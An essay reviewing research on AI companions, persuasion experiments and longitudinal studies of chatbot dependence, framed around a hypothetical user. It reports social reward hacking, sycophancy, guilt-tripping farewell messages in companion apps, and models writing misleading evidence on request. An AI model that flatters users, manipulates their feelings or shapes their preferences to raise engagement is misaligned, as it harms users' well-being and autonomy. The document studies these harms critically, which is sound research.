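Suppose Ruth has come to think of herself as the patient sister. In March the chatbot reminded her that it had heard only her side. If it stopped reminding her over the summer, the people best placed to correct her were her sister, whom she was avoiding, and the friends she no longer rang. Ruth could hold this flattering view of herself and still pass Christman's test for autonomy, which doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. The view would count against her autonomy on McLeod's account, which requires a person's trust in her own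 judgement to be justified.

Whether praise helps or harms a user therefore depends on how she already saw herself. Praise may give a person who has always underrated her judgement a truer view of it, but it will move someone who already thought too well of himself further from the truth. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is. That would help people who want candour, but those who most need it may be the least likely to choose it. The provider would still choose the default setting, and Replika alone passed 40 million users in 2025.

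### Socioaffective alignment

*Alignment* is the work of getting AI systems to do what they ought to do, including what their users want. Much of this work assumes that a user's wants are fixed before she uses the system and that her feedback shows how well the system has met them. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that a long relationship with an AI can change both what she wants and how she judges the result. They propose *socioaffective alignment*, which means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the user and the AI influence each other.

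They think this matters whether or not the relationship is real, because perceiving a relationship is enough to affect the user. She is more likely to perceive one if each side's behaviour affects the other, if the AI seems irreplaceable, and if past conversations carry over into later ones. The AI's memory and its ability to carry out tasks for her strengthen all three of these conditions.

Kirk and colleagues are especially concerned about what they call "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. The usual example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. If Ruth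 has learned over the summer to prefer advice that leaves her little to do, the chatbot can please her more easily in September than it could in March. Her ratings would go up, and a developer who relied on them would think the chatbot had improved.

Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas for a user in such a relationship. She may have to weigh what she wants now against what will be good for her later, and balance AI companionship against human company. She also has to keep her choices her own while the AI helps to shape her preferences. Kirk and colleagues don't claim to resolve these dilemmas, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence.

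Knox and colleagues illustrate the conflict between present and later wants with the example of offering a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. Frankfurt's theory would favour helping her to stop, if that is the desire she wants to act on.

Kirk and colleagues suggest, among other things, building systems that help users notice patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This would be rather like building Christman's test into the product. Like that test, it would work poorly for users whose standards have already changed, and the company whose chatbot influenced them would choose which patterns to show them.

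### Many small delegations

Kirk and colleagues focus mostly on changes in what users want. In 2026, several writers made a related argument about what users can still do for themselves.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) treats autonomy as something people exchange for help. Each time a user delegates a task, she gets the result but a little less practice at doing it, and the system learns more about her. Skills fade with disuse, so she has slightly more reason to delegate next time. She still has the formal authority to decide. The LessWrong forum post *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* describes the outcome as quiet because each step "was, on its own, the sensible call".

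On this argument, Ruth agreed to each piece of advice but not to becoming worse at deciding. By September it may be reasonable for her to ask about a party, because she is out of practice.

Making the final decision may not give Ruth much control either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that choosing whether to use something an AI made doesn't by itself give a user control over the action it leads to. If the chatbot writes a message to the man she has been seeing, Ruth decides whether to send it. But the chatbot may have made the message warmer than she feels, and he will reply to that warmth.

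Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, also see the harm as arising over the whole course of a relationship, as decisions "migrate to the system". They doubt that making chatbots less warm would prevent it. In their view, a chatbot that coolly offers options can do the same harm as one that says it understands, if both are available without limit.

The weak point in this argument is the inference that delegating many tasks leads to a loss of autonomy. People who leave spelling and navigation to software lose some skill at both, but few have less control over their lives. The LessWrong post expresses fair confidence that successful delegation encourages more of it, but much less confidence that the result is disempowerment rather than ordinary, useful help.

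Treating autonomy as a single resource hides the difference between the skills Meyers describes, which are for making decisions, and the skills for carrying them out, which Ruth could often do without. Speaking of a transfer to the chatbot is also misleading, because the chatbot doesn't become more autonomous as Ruth becomes less so. If anyone gains power over her, it is the provider, because it can change the advice she now relies on.

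### How companions can support autonomy

A man with a stammer might spend weeks practising with an AI companion before asking his manager for a pay rise. He would rely on it heavily, but it would help him speak for himself. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) makes a similar point about romantic AI companions. These may let some users practise relationship skills safely before trying them with people, and may support those cut off from human partners by anxiety, trauma or distance.

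*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of intimacy between people and AI, has categories for users who describe their companion as preparation for human encounters or say it supplements their human relationships. It also has categories for users who want less human company than before or have become less patient with human faults. The categories don't show how common each experience is. Trials that follow users over time are a better guide to that.

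Without an AI companion, some people would realistically have no one to turn to. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that companions have given isolated users meaningful support, and in some cases eased suicidal thoughts among students who had no one else to talk to. They argue that restricting companions wouldn't give these users friends and might drive them to unsupervised products.

Knox and colleagues also accept that companions might increase users' autonomy, but they assess harm by comparing the actual world both with one in which the companion doesn't exist and with one in which it had been designed more responsibly. A lonely man may be much better off with his companion than without it. But if it makes him feel guilty whenever he logs off, he is still worse off than he needs to be, since a better design could give him the same support without the guilt.

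Users may also understand their situation better than outsiders do. Lange cites research in which people who used companion chatbots reported good effects on their social lives, while people who didn't use them predicted bad ones. The non-users may have been guessing, but this doesn't show that the users are right. Those who had bad experiences may have stopped using the chatbots, and dependence can make people approve of what they depend on.

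Lange also describes users who save their conversations, compare versions of their companion and look for alternatives in case the company changes it. He suggests that this may be a rational response to depending on something a company can change at any time, though it could look like obsession to an outsider.

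## What can a test of one conversation show?

Users of AI companions and people who have never tried one disagree about how companions affect their users. Neither group's opinion settles the question, but an experiment can avoid relying on either. Most experiments on AI influence last for a single conversation, so they produce the kind of evidence needed to apply the single-exchange standard.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot can talk people into supporting a tax on sugary drinks. She asks each participant to rate their support from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to discuss either the tax or gardening with the chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rates the tax again. If average support rises by 15 points in the first group and by 2 in the second, the effect is 13 points. She needs the gardening group because being asked twice sometimes changes people's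 answers.

### AI against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a position on UK policy and then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for six exchanges over about 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

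The researchers gave the humans several advantages. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them vote on which policy positions everyone would argue for. The debaters had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

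| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters' improvement after coaching was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

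The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They restricted length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

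### What an effect size leaves out

Two participants might each move from 40 to 60 on a question about rent control. One reads figures she hadn't known, compares them with what has happened on her own street, and changes her mind. The other loses track of the argument and gives in because he thinks the chatbot knows more than he does. Each adds 20 points to the total. The first case is rational persuasion in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense, while the second is close to what they treat as manipulation, because he couldn't follow the argument.

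Long, factual replies could produce either kind of change, because they give people more reasons but also more to check. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, which doesn't call for exploiting anyone's guilt. They also counted fact-checkable claims and found that the debaters made about 50% more of them after coaching. But a count doesn't show whether the claims were relevant or whether the participant understood them. To find that out, a researcher would have to read the transcripts and ask people to explain in their own words why they changed their minds.

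The donations raise the same difficulty. Someone may give £5 because she has learned what the charity does, or because giving is the quickest way to end an uncomfortable conversation.

A small effect isn't reassuring either. A chatbot could bully a user without persuading her, and the experiment would record no effect. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish the process of persuasion from its outcome. The single-exchange standard is mainly about the process, but an effect size measures an outcome.

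A test like this also can't identify the people whose minds the AI changed, and a judgement about autonomy is always about a particular person. Of the people who began by opposing the position they were to discuss, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Some of that 48% would have changed their minds whoever they talked to. Random assignment shows the AI's average effect, but it can't separate those people from the ones who changed their minds because of the AI.

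### A chatbot that gave no advice

The persuaders in these experiments had instructions to persuade, but as far as we know, Ruth's chatbot did not. In a closer comparison, *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people with real dilemmas from Reddit. In one dilemma much like Ruth's, someone has the chance of a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now.

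Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. They had no AI help with the first or third. For the second, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" that could help someone reason but must not recommend anything or promote any value.

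After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to their ties and duties to others. Compared with a control group that had only read the list, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6, or about a third to a half of a standard deviation. They mostly rated their own success and standing as more important, while their concern for other people did not fall much. All three chatbots shifted people in roughly the same direction, and by the third dilemma the difference from the control group had disappeared.

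A decision can outlast the priorities that produced it, so even a shift that fades within the hour can do harm. If someone emails her resignation while success looks unusually important, she will still have resigned in the morning. She could then apply Christman's test with her usual priorities back in place, and might well be dismayed. A researcher who measured her values only the next day would miss the shift.

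The experiment doesn't show that this happens. Rahman and colleagues didn't score what the participants recommended, so the shift in values may not have changed anyone's advice. The participants were also advising strangers, and people may be easier or harder to influence when the job is their own. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the list, so some of the shift may have come from thinking for longer. That would make it less worrying, because a friend who asks what you really want might have the same effect, and few people would say she disrespected your autonomy.

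Even so, the result challenges the view that a chatbot is neutral as long as it makes no recommendation. These chatbots selected which considerations to raise and how much to say about each. An evaluator checking one of the transcripts for bad advice might find none and have no reason to suspect that the reader's priorities had changed.

### Do people notice, and do warnings help?

People could allow for a chatbot's influence if they knew about it. But none of the participants' ratings of the "thinking partner", including its quality, likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, reliably predicted a change in their values. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot designed to change moral judgements changed them for two weeks. Participants found that chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one.

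Warnings don't seem to solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues cite research on writing assistants biased towards one side of a debate, in which most participants were unaware of the influence and warning them didn't reduce it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers, led by Isabel Gallegos and Sterling Williams-Ceci, in which messages labelled as AI-generated or possibly biased could still persuade people.

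This is a problem for informed consent, because a user can receive the disclosure, understand it, and still not know how far her opinion has moved. Warnings can still be useful, though. The leaflet with a hay fever tablet says that it may cause drowsiness. Reading the leaflet doesn't prevent drowsiness, but it lets a patient decide not to take the tablet before a long drive. A label on a chatbot could help in the same way if it led a user to talk to her sister or sleep on the chatbot's answer before deciding. An experiment that measures only whether a label makes the message less persuasive will miss this benefit.

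Fan and colleagues tried training people instead. About half of their final sample of 274 American adults played a 15-minute game as a language model in training, for instance guessing the next word in a sentence or picking whichever of two answers would earn a higher reward. The others watched a short video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to Save the Children, to give money with no real cause behind it, or to choose a "featured" hotel. The participants knew that no real money would change hands.

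Among people who had played the game, 48% did what the chatbot steered them towards, compared with 59% of those who had watched the video. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, the researchers estimated a 42% reduction in the odds, which sounds larger than an 11-point drop but describes much the same result. The evidence is fairly thin, because the overall difference was only just statistically significant and none of the three situations showed a clear effect separately.

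The game may also have made people more resistant to the honest request. Donations to Save the Children fell from 76% to 69%, about as much as payments to the chatbot with no cause, which fell from 32% to 26%. There were also some signs of better judgement, such as players rating the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the video group did. But a fall in persuasion shows only that more people said no, and people can turn down every request without being any better at judging them.

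### When people say a decision was their own

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they decided for themselves. Fan and colleagues asked participants to rate how much their decision was "based on my own judgment rather than on the agent's influence". Those who gave higher ratings were less likely to have made the choice the chatbot steered them toward.

Participants rated how far they had used their own judgement after they had decided, and anyone who has just refused a pushy chatbot can easily say that she did. The average rating was highest, at 6.2 out of 7, for the chatbot that asked for money and offered nothing in return, which was also the one most people refused. This could mean that independent people resist persuasion, but the rating may also partly reflect the fact that someone said no.

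The wording adds to the problem because it treats judgement and influence as alternatives. If a colleague shows you the timetable and you take an earlier train, you have used your own judgement and he has influenced you. A participant who gave to Save the Children because the chatbot explained what the charity does was in the same position, and had no good way to say so. (The printed answers ran from "very ineffective" to "very effective", which hardly fits the statement, so some people may have guessed what the question meant.)

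The same survey also asked whether people felt they had enough information to make an informed decision. Those who gave higher ratings were more likely to have gone along with the chatbot, whereas those who felt more independent were more likely to have refused. The single-exchange standard requires consent to be both informed and voluntary, so an evaluator who relied on only one of these questions could badly misjudge who had given such consent.

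It might be better to ask which reason moved the person and whether she would have accepted it from a stranger. These questions are closer to what Dworkin meant by critical reflection, though people can be wrong about their reasons too.

### Replacing the participants with AI

Experiments on people are slow, and some would be unethical, such as testing whether a chatbot can defraud pensioners of their savings. So researchers often have one AI try to persuade another and use a program or a third AI to score the result. In Han, Du and colleagues' *Ψ-Bench* (2026), ten models try to change the opinion, mindset or behaviour of simulated people with detailed personalities. One model, DeepSeek-v3.2, plays all the simulated people and also scores the results on nine-point scales.

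Simulated people are an uncertain guide to real ones. Scores from 50 conversations with five volunteers correlated only moderately, at 0.45 to 0.50, with scores from simulated versions of the same volunteers. Fan and colleagues found a larger gap. Only 32% of the people who had watched the video agreed to the request for money, while OpenAI had reported that its model succeeded up to 57% of the time against an AI target in a similar test.

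Different tests also rank models differently. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published methods and ran them all on the same fifteen models. In one, the model plays a con artist, and in another it tries to trick its partner into saying a secret word. Others set more benign goals, such as encouraging a simulated diner to eat less meat. Seven of the fifteen models came first on at least one method.

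The eight methods that gave consistent results had an average rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 means that two methods put the models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Among the five most advanced models, the average was about zero, so the choice of test could largely determine which of them looks most persuasive.

Part of the explanation is that some models refuse some of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five methods that involve rational persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused to play the secret-word game at all. GPT-5.6 Sol often declined less openly. When told to write misleading evidence for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it complied, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the middle-ranked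 model.

A low score can therefore mean that a model can't manipulate people or that it usually won't. What matters most to Ruth is what her chatbot will do in ordinary use. A regulator may also need to know what the model could do if someone got around its refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success, which would help with both questions. They caution that their results apply to the methods as they adapted them, and that nine methods are too few to fully explain the disagreement.

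These tests are useful because they can show that a model will use a guilt trip when told to, but they can't show whether a choice was a person's own. A simulated diner has only the values its prompt gives it, and no life for the choice to fit into.

### Farewells to companion apps

On the night in May when Ruth typed goodnight, the chatbot replied that people always seem to leave when things get difficult. Replies like this are common in companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 real farewells on the most downloaded companion apps. In 37% of them, the app answered with one of six emotional tactics, such as making users feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as though it were physically holding them back.

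The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After people said goodbye, manipulative replies increased their engagement with the chatbot by up to 14 times. The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and to anger at the pressure rather than enjoyment, so some of the extra messages may have been complaints.

This research provides evidence that the persuasion experiments lack. The audit of farewells is evidence about the process, because it records what the apps wrote, and the experiments are evidence about the outcome. An evaluator can object to the process without waiting for the outcome. Even if a user ignores the guilt trip and logs off, the message was still an attempt to use her feelings against her decision to leave.

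The single-exchange standard works well here because the user has just said what she wants to do, so nobody has to guess at her deeper values or find out how her friendships are going. The September reply about Ruth's job is much harder to judge, since she hadn't decided anything when she asked.

The participants in these experiments seem to have been better at noticing influence than the people who used biased writing assistants. The same tactics that kept them talking also made them more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it. A company that measured only the length of one conversation would count a reply that used these tactics as a success, even if it later drove the customer away. Noticing the manipulation evidently didn't stop it from working on people in general, which is another reason not to put too much faith in warnings.

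A provider could stop its chatbot from ever guilt-tripping users who say they are going to bed and still keep them talking, for example by having it end each reply with an interesting question. Any one of those questions would be hard to object to.

### What a first conversation can't include

In most of these experiments, the chatbot has no history with the participant. By September, Ruth's chatbot may have had six months of her confidences to draw on. When Han and colleagues gave models a full profile of the simulated person, persuasion scores rose by 18% on average. An invented profile supplied all at once is only a rough substitute for what a real user reveals over months, but the result suggests that a first conversation may understate how persuasive a chatbot can be later.

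Repeated contact could also change the effects themselves. The shift towards personal interests was gone by the next task. If Ruth consults a chatbot before every decision, she might shift slightly each time, and so make most of her decisions under its influence even though no single shift lasts. Or she might get used to the chatbot and stop responding this way. Rahman and colleagues leave this open and call for studies of repeated use.

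A participant who talks to a chatbot for 14 minutes also has little reason to trust it beyond what she thinks of chatbots generally. Ruth has had months of advice that mostly turned out well, and it is sensible to check a reliable source less often, as people do with a good pharmacist. But she might then miss a bad reply in September that she would have caught in March. She could also be more likely to catch it, if she has learned which subjects the chatbot is bad at.

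The loss of alternatives is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Participants go home to the same friends they had before, and they lose nothing by refusing the chatbot. No ethics committee would let a researcher cut half the participants off from their friends to see whether they became easier to persuade. The results therefore mostly describe people who can ask someone else, and on Brison's account having that option is part of what makes their choices autonomous.

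A test of one conversation also usually measures the wrong change for this purpose. It records what someone thinks about rent control, or whether she gives £5, but not whom she will ask next time. Her opinion might stay the same while she becomes slightly more likely to consult the chatbot again. Rahman and colleagues did ask people whether they would use the "thinking partner" for similar questions in future, and on average they were fairly willing. It would take months to find out whether they actually went back, and whether they then rang their friends less often.

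## What appears when the same users are followed over time?

A few research teams have followed the same people for weeks, and one has done so for about a year. In a longitudinal trial, researchers randomly assign people to conditions, such as a warm or a formal chatbot, and measure them repeatedly. They could have given Ruth a warm chatbot in March and compared her with people who got a formal one. In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals, without assigning them to conditions. They would only have asked Ruth, in March and September, how much she used her chatbot and how she was getting on.

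### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial with a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. (Hannah Rose Kirk also led the paper on socioaffective alignment.) The participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten of those who started stayed until the end.

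The chatbots differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works out a reply. To vary the chatbots' behavior, Kirk and colleagues trained a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern they could add to or subtract from those numbers. Adding it made the model joke, express feelings and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used two strengths in each direction, plus the unaltered model. A participant could have undone a simpler method, such as an instruction to be friendly, by asking the chatbot to behave differently, but the steered models hardly changed when the researchers simulated such requests.

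The warm versions weren't far from the norm. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model fell between the unaltered chatbot and the milder of the two warm versions.

The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal matters or debate UK policy, and to use a chatbot that could or couldn't draw on earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a survey about a month later. They came from the same pool, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of use. Comparisons between the two studies are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons between warm and cold chatbots.

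### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone may keep picking up their phone long after it has stopped amusing them.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation to rate from 0 to 100 how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, which participants reported every Friday by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

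In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because people found the warm chatbots a little less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging by about the same amount. They never found the warm chatbots more helpful.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose in every group by about 2 points a week, and faster where the chatbot was warmer. It was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment was strongest with the milder warm version, and that the warmest one put some people off.

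Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement can also fade while attachment grows in a good marriage. They are more worried about this case because participants felt less connected and less understood as the weeks passed, especially with the warm versions.

One weakness of the measure of wanting is that some of the sadness may have been about the study ending, since the researchers paid people £12 an hour and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. That could explain part of the rise in every group, but not why the people with warm chatbots were sadder, since everyone had the same pay.

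Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% did it. These people had also reported more separation distress, at 66 points against 36 for the rest. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. But the warm chatbots didn't get more goodbyes than the cold ones overall, because goodbyes were also common with the coldest version. The test is therefore stronger evidence that repeated contact builds attachment than that warmth does.

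The researchers then sorted individuals by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one in 11 when they compare people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot to people who debated policy with a cold one.

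"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The classification uses the direction of two trends, so it groups someone whose ratings drifted slightly with someone whose ratings moved a lot. It also doesn't show that any of these people would have found it hard to stop using the chatbot, or would have coped worse without it.

A less prominent result, about reliance, may matter more for Ruth. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the chatbot between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. A warm chatbot raised reliance by only about 3 points. Talking about personal matters raised it by nearly 9, and the gap between the personal and political conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Some gap is expected because a debate about rail fares gives people little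 advice to act on, but the growth is harder to explain that way. The pattern fits Xu and colleagues' doubt that making chatbots less warm would stop people handing over their decisions, and it suggests that Ruth could have ended up asking her chatbot about everything even if it wasn't affectionate.

### Did it do them any good?

Attachment to a chatbot is less worrying if the chatbot helps the user. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month. The warm chatbots made no detectable difference to any of these measures compared with the cold ones. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month.

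Those who had discussed personal matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy debaters had improved and those who discussed personal matters had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, though the comparison with the one-session group wasn't random.

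Other trials have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial with students at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, presumably because students were making friends, but it fell faster among those who had the AI programme. These students also became more resilient and maintained some positive feelings better than the others. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness companion did better emotionally than students without one.

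These results don't contradict the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The students' programmes were designed to improve well-being, while Kirk and colleagues altered a general-purpose model to make it friendlier. The students in the control groups also had no AI programme, whereas nearly everyone in the month-long UK trial talked to a chatbot.

The same review describes another comparison relevant to Ruth's friends, in which people who texted daily with a randomly chosen human peer became less lonely than people who texted daily with an AI companion. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Still, a chatbot can be better than nothing but worse than a randomly chosen peer, and a trial that compares it only with nothing won't show whether a peer would have helped more.

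### Heavy use, chosen and assigned

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another four-week trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

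The assigned conditions had small effects. After controlling for time spent, people assigned to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were less dependent than text users, though the advantages of voice faded among people who used it for longer.

The better-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and had higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers didn't set how long anyone talked. Daily averages ranged from one minute to 28, and a person having a bad month might well have talked for longer. The researchers did assign the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, and the questions they registered in advance, listed in *Investigating Affective Use and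 Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about those.

Across the whole trial, both loneliness and socialising fell slightly. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused these changes. In the student trial, the control group became less lonely too, and without that group the researchers might have credited the AI with all of the improvement.

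### A year on Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers asked how intensively people used the app, whether they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it. They also asked six questions about well-being, including loneliness and satisfaction with life.

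People who used the app intensively at the start were more likely to be using it intensively a year later, to confide in it more, and to use it more for companionship. Of the 439 users, 108 had stopped using it.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether early use predicted later well-being. They separated a *direct* effect from an *indirect* one that runs through continued use. Other things being equal, a person whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average at the start was 0.42 standard deviations above average at follow-up. Each standard deviation of use at follow-up was associated with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower. The indirect effect is the product of 0.42 and −0.08, or about −0.03.

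The indirect effects for companionship and confiding were very small, at about −0.02, and the one for companionship was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used people's own ratings instead of their descriptions of the relationship. None of the direct effects was distinguishable from zero, so once Zhang and colleagues accounted for later use, early use added no reliable information about how someone would feel a year later. Well-being at the start was a much stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.75.

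The researchers also found that people who used the app more at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and that those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations gives another indirect effect of about −0.02. For intensity of use, the total association with well-being was about −0.08, and contact accounted for less than a third of it, which doesn't quite support Zhang and colleagues' claim that reduced contact mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being. The remaining −0.06 could have been due to chance. But among the 331 people who still used the app, the remaining association was −0.11 for both intensity and confiding, and statistically significant in each case.

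### Why this doesn't show displacement

*Displacement* means that time with an AI replaces time with people. It is natural to suspect displacement in Ruth's case, because she talks to her chatbot more and rings her friends less. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but also with other explanations.

These people chose for themselves whether to use Character.AI. A man whose marriage ends in the middle of the year might lose the friends he shared with his wife, feel miserable and start talking to a character on the app every night. He would show exactly the pattern that displacement predicts, even though the app did not cause him to lose those friends. The analysis adjusted for how happy people were at the start, but that does not account for a divorce that came later.

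They also measured in-person contact only once, at follow-up, with one question about the past week. Without an earlier figure, the survey can't show that anyone's contact with people fell. It also can't show which came first, because people reported their app use, contact with others and well-being at the same time.

743 people didn't return for the second survey. Many had left the website through which Zhang and colleagues recruited them. But those who returned had been less happy at the start than those who didn't, and had used the app less intensively. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. This difference doesn't by itself show a decline, because the first average includes everybody and the second only the people who returned. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropouts, but they accept that it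 can't remove bias from differences they didn't measure.

A trial can test displacement better, by changing how much people use AI and measuring the effect on their social lives. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers had people stop using AI for a time, which made them less lonely and increased their social interaction. Among the 442 people who answered a further survey two weeks after the break ended, those who had taken the break were still using AI less than before and were still less lonely than the control group. The two groups did not clearly differ in emotional state or other measures of well-being.

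This trial also comes closer than the others to testing dependence, because it shows what people do when they try to cut down. Many evidently could, but the most dependent users may have been the least willing to sign up, and stopping for a study is easier than stopping alone.

Friendships can suffer even if people see each other as often as before. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) takes its title from the main finding of a trial with 1,400 American adults. The researchers assigned them to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none, and those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal advice over three weeks. If something similar happened to Ruth, she might still meet her two friends every Thursday but find that their company had become harder work, which a count of their meetings would not show. The researchers also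 asked participants every week whether they preferred AI or humans for personal advice, which is close to what we would most like to know about Ruth.

### What dependence scales measure

Researchers usually measure dependence with a questionnaire, and which one they choose affects who looks dependent. Many are adapted from addiction tests. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Fang and colleagues used, measures symptoms such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* objects that scales like this measure different habits along a single dimension. Someone who uses AI all day to work faster and someone who uses it out of loneliness could get similar scores.

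The scale in that paper, the LLM-D12, scores task-related (*instrumental*) and relational dependence separately. One of the six instrumental statements is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and one of the six relational ones is "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". People rate each statement from 1 to 6, with no neutral option. Among 386 Spanish adults, the two scores were related but distinct. Both were higher in people who trusted their AI more and in people with more signs of internet addiction.

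Ruth might score high on the first half and low on the second. She knows the chatbot is a machine and doesn't treat it as a friend, but she no longer decides much without it. An evaluator who looked only for emotional attachment would probably miss this reliance.

Even the instrumental score combines statements that matter differently for autonomy. Besides confidence in decisions, it covers losing track of time while using the AI and finding tasks more rewarding with it. A manager who enjoys drafting emails with a chatbot could therefore score as high as a woman who can't choose a flat without one. On Govier's account, the statement about confidence would matter much more than the others because it concerns trust in one's own judgement. An evaluator interested in autonomy should read the individual answers as well as the total.

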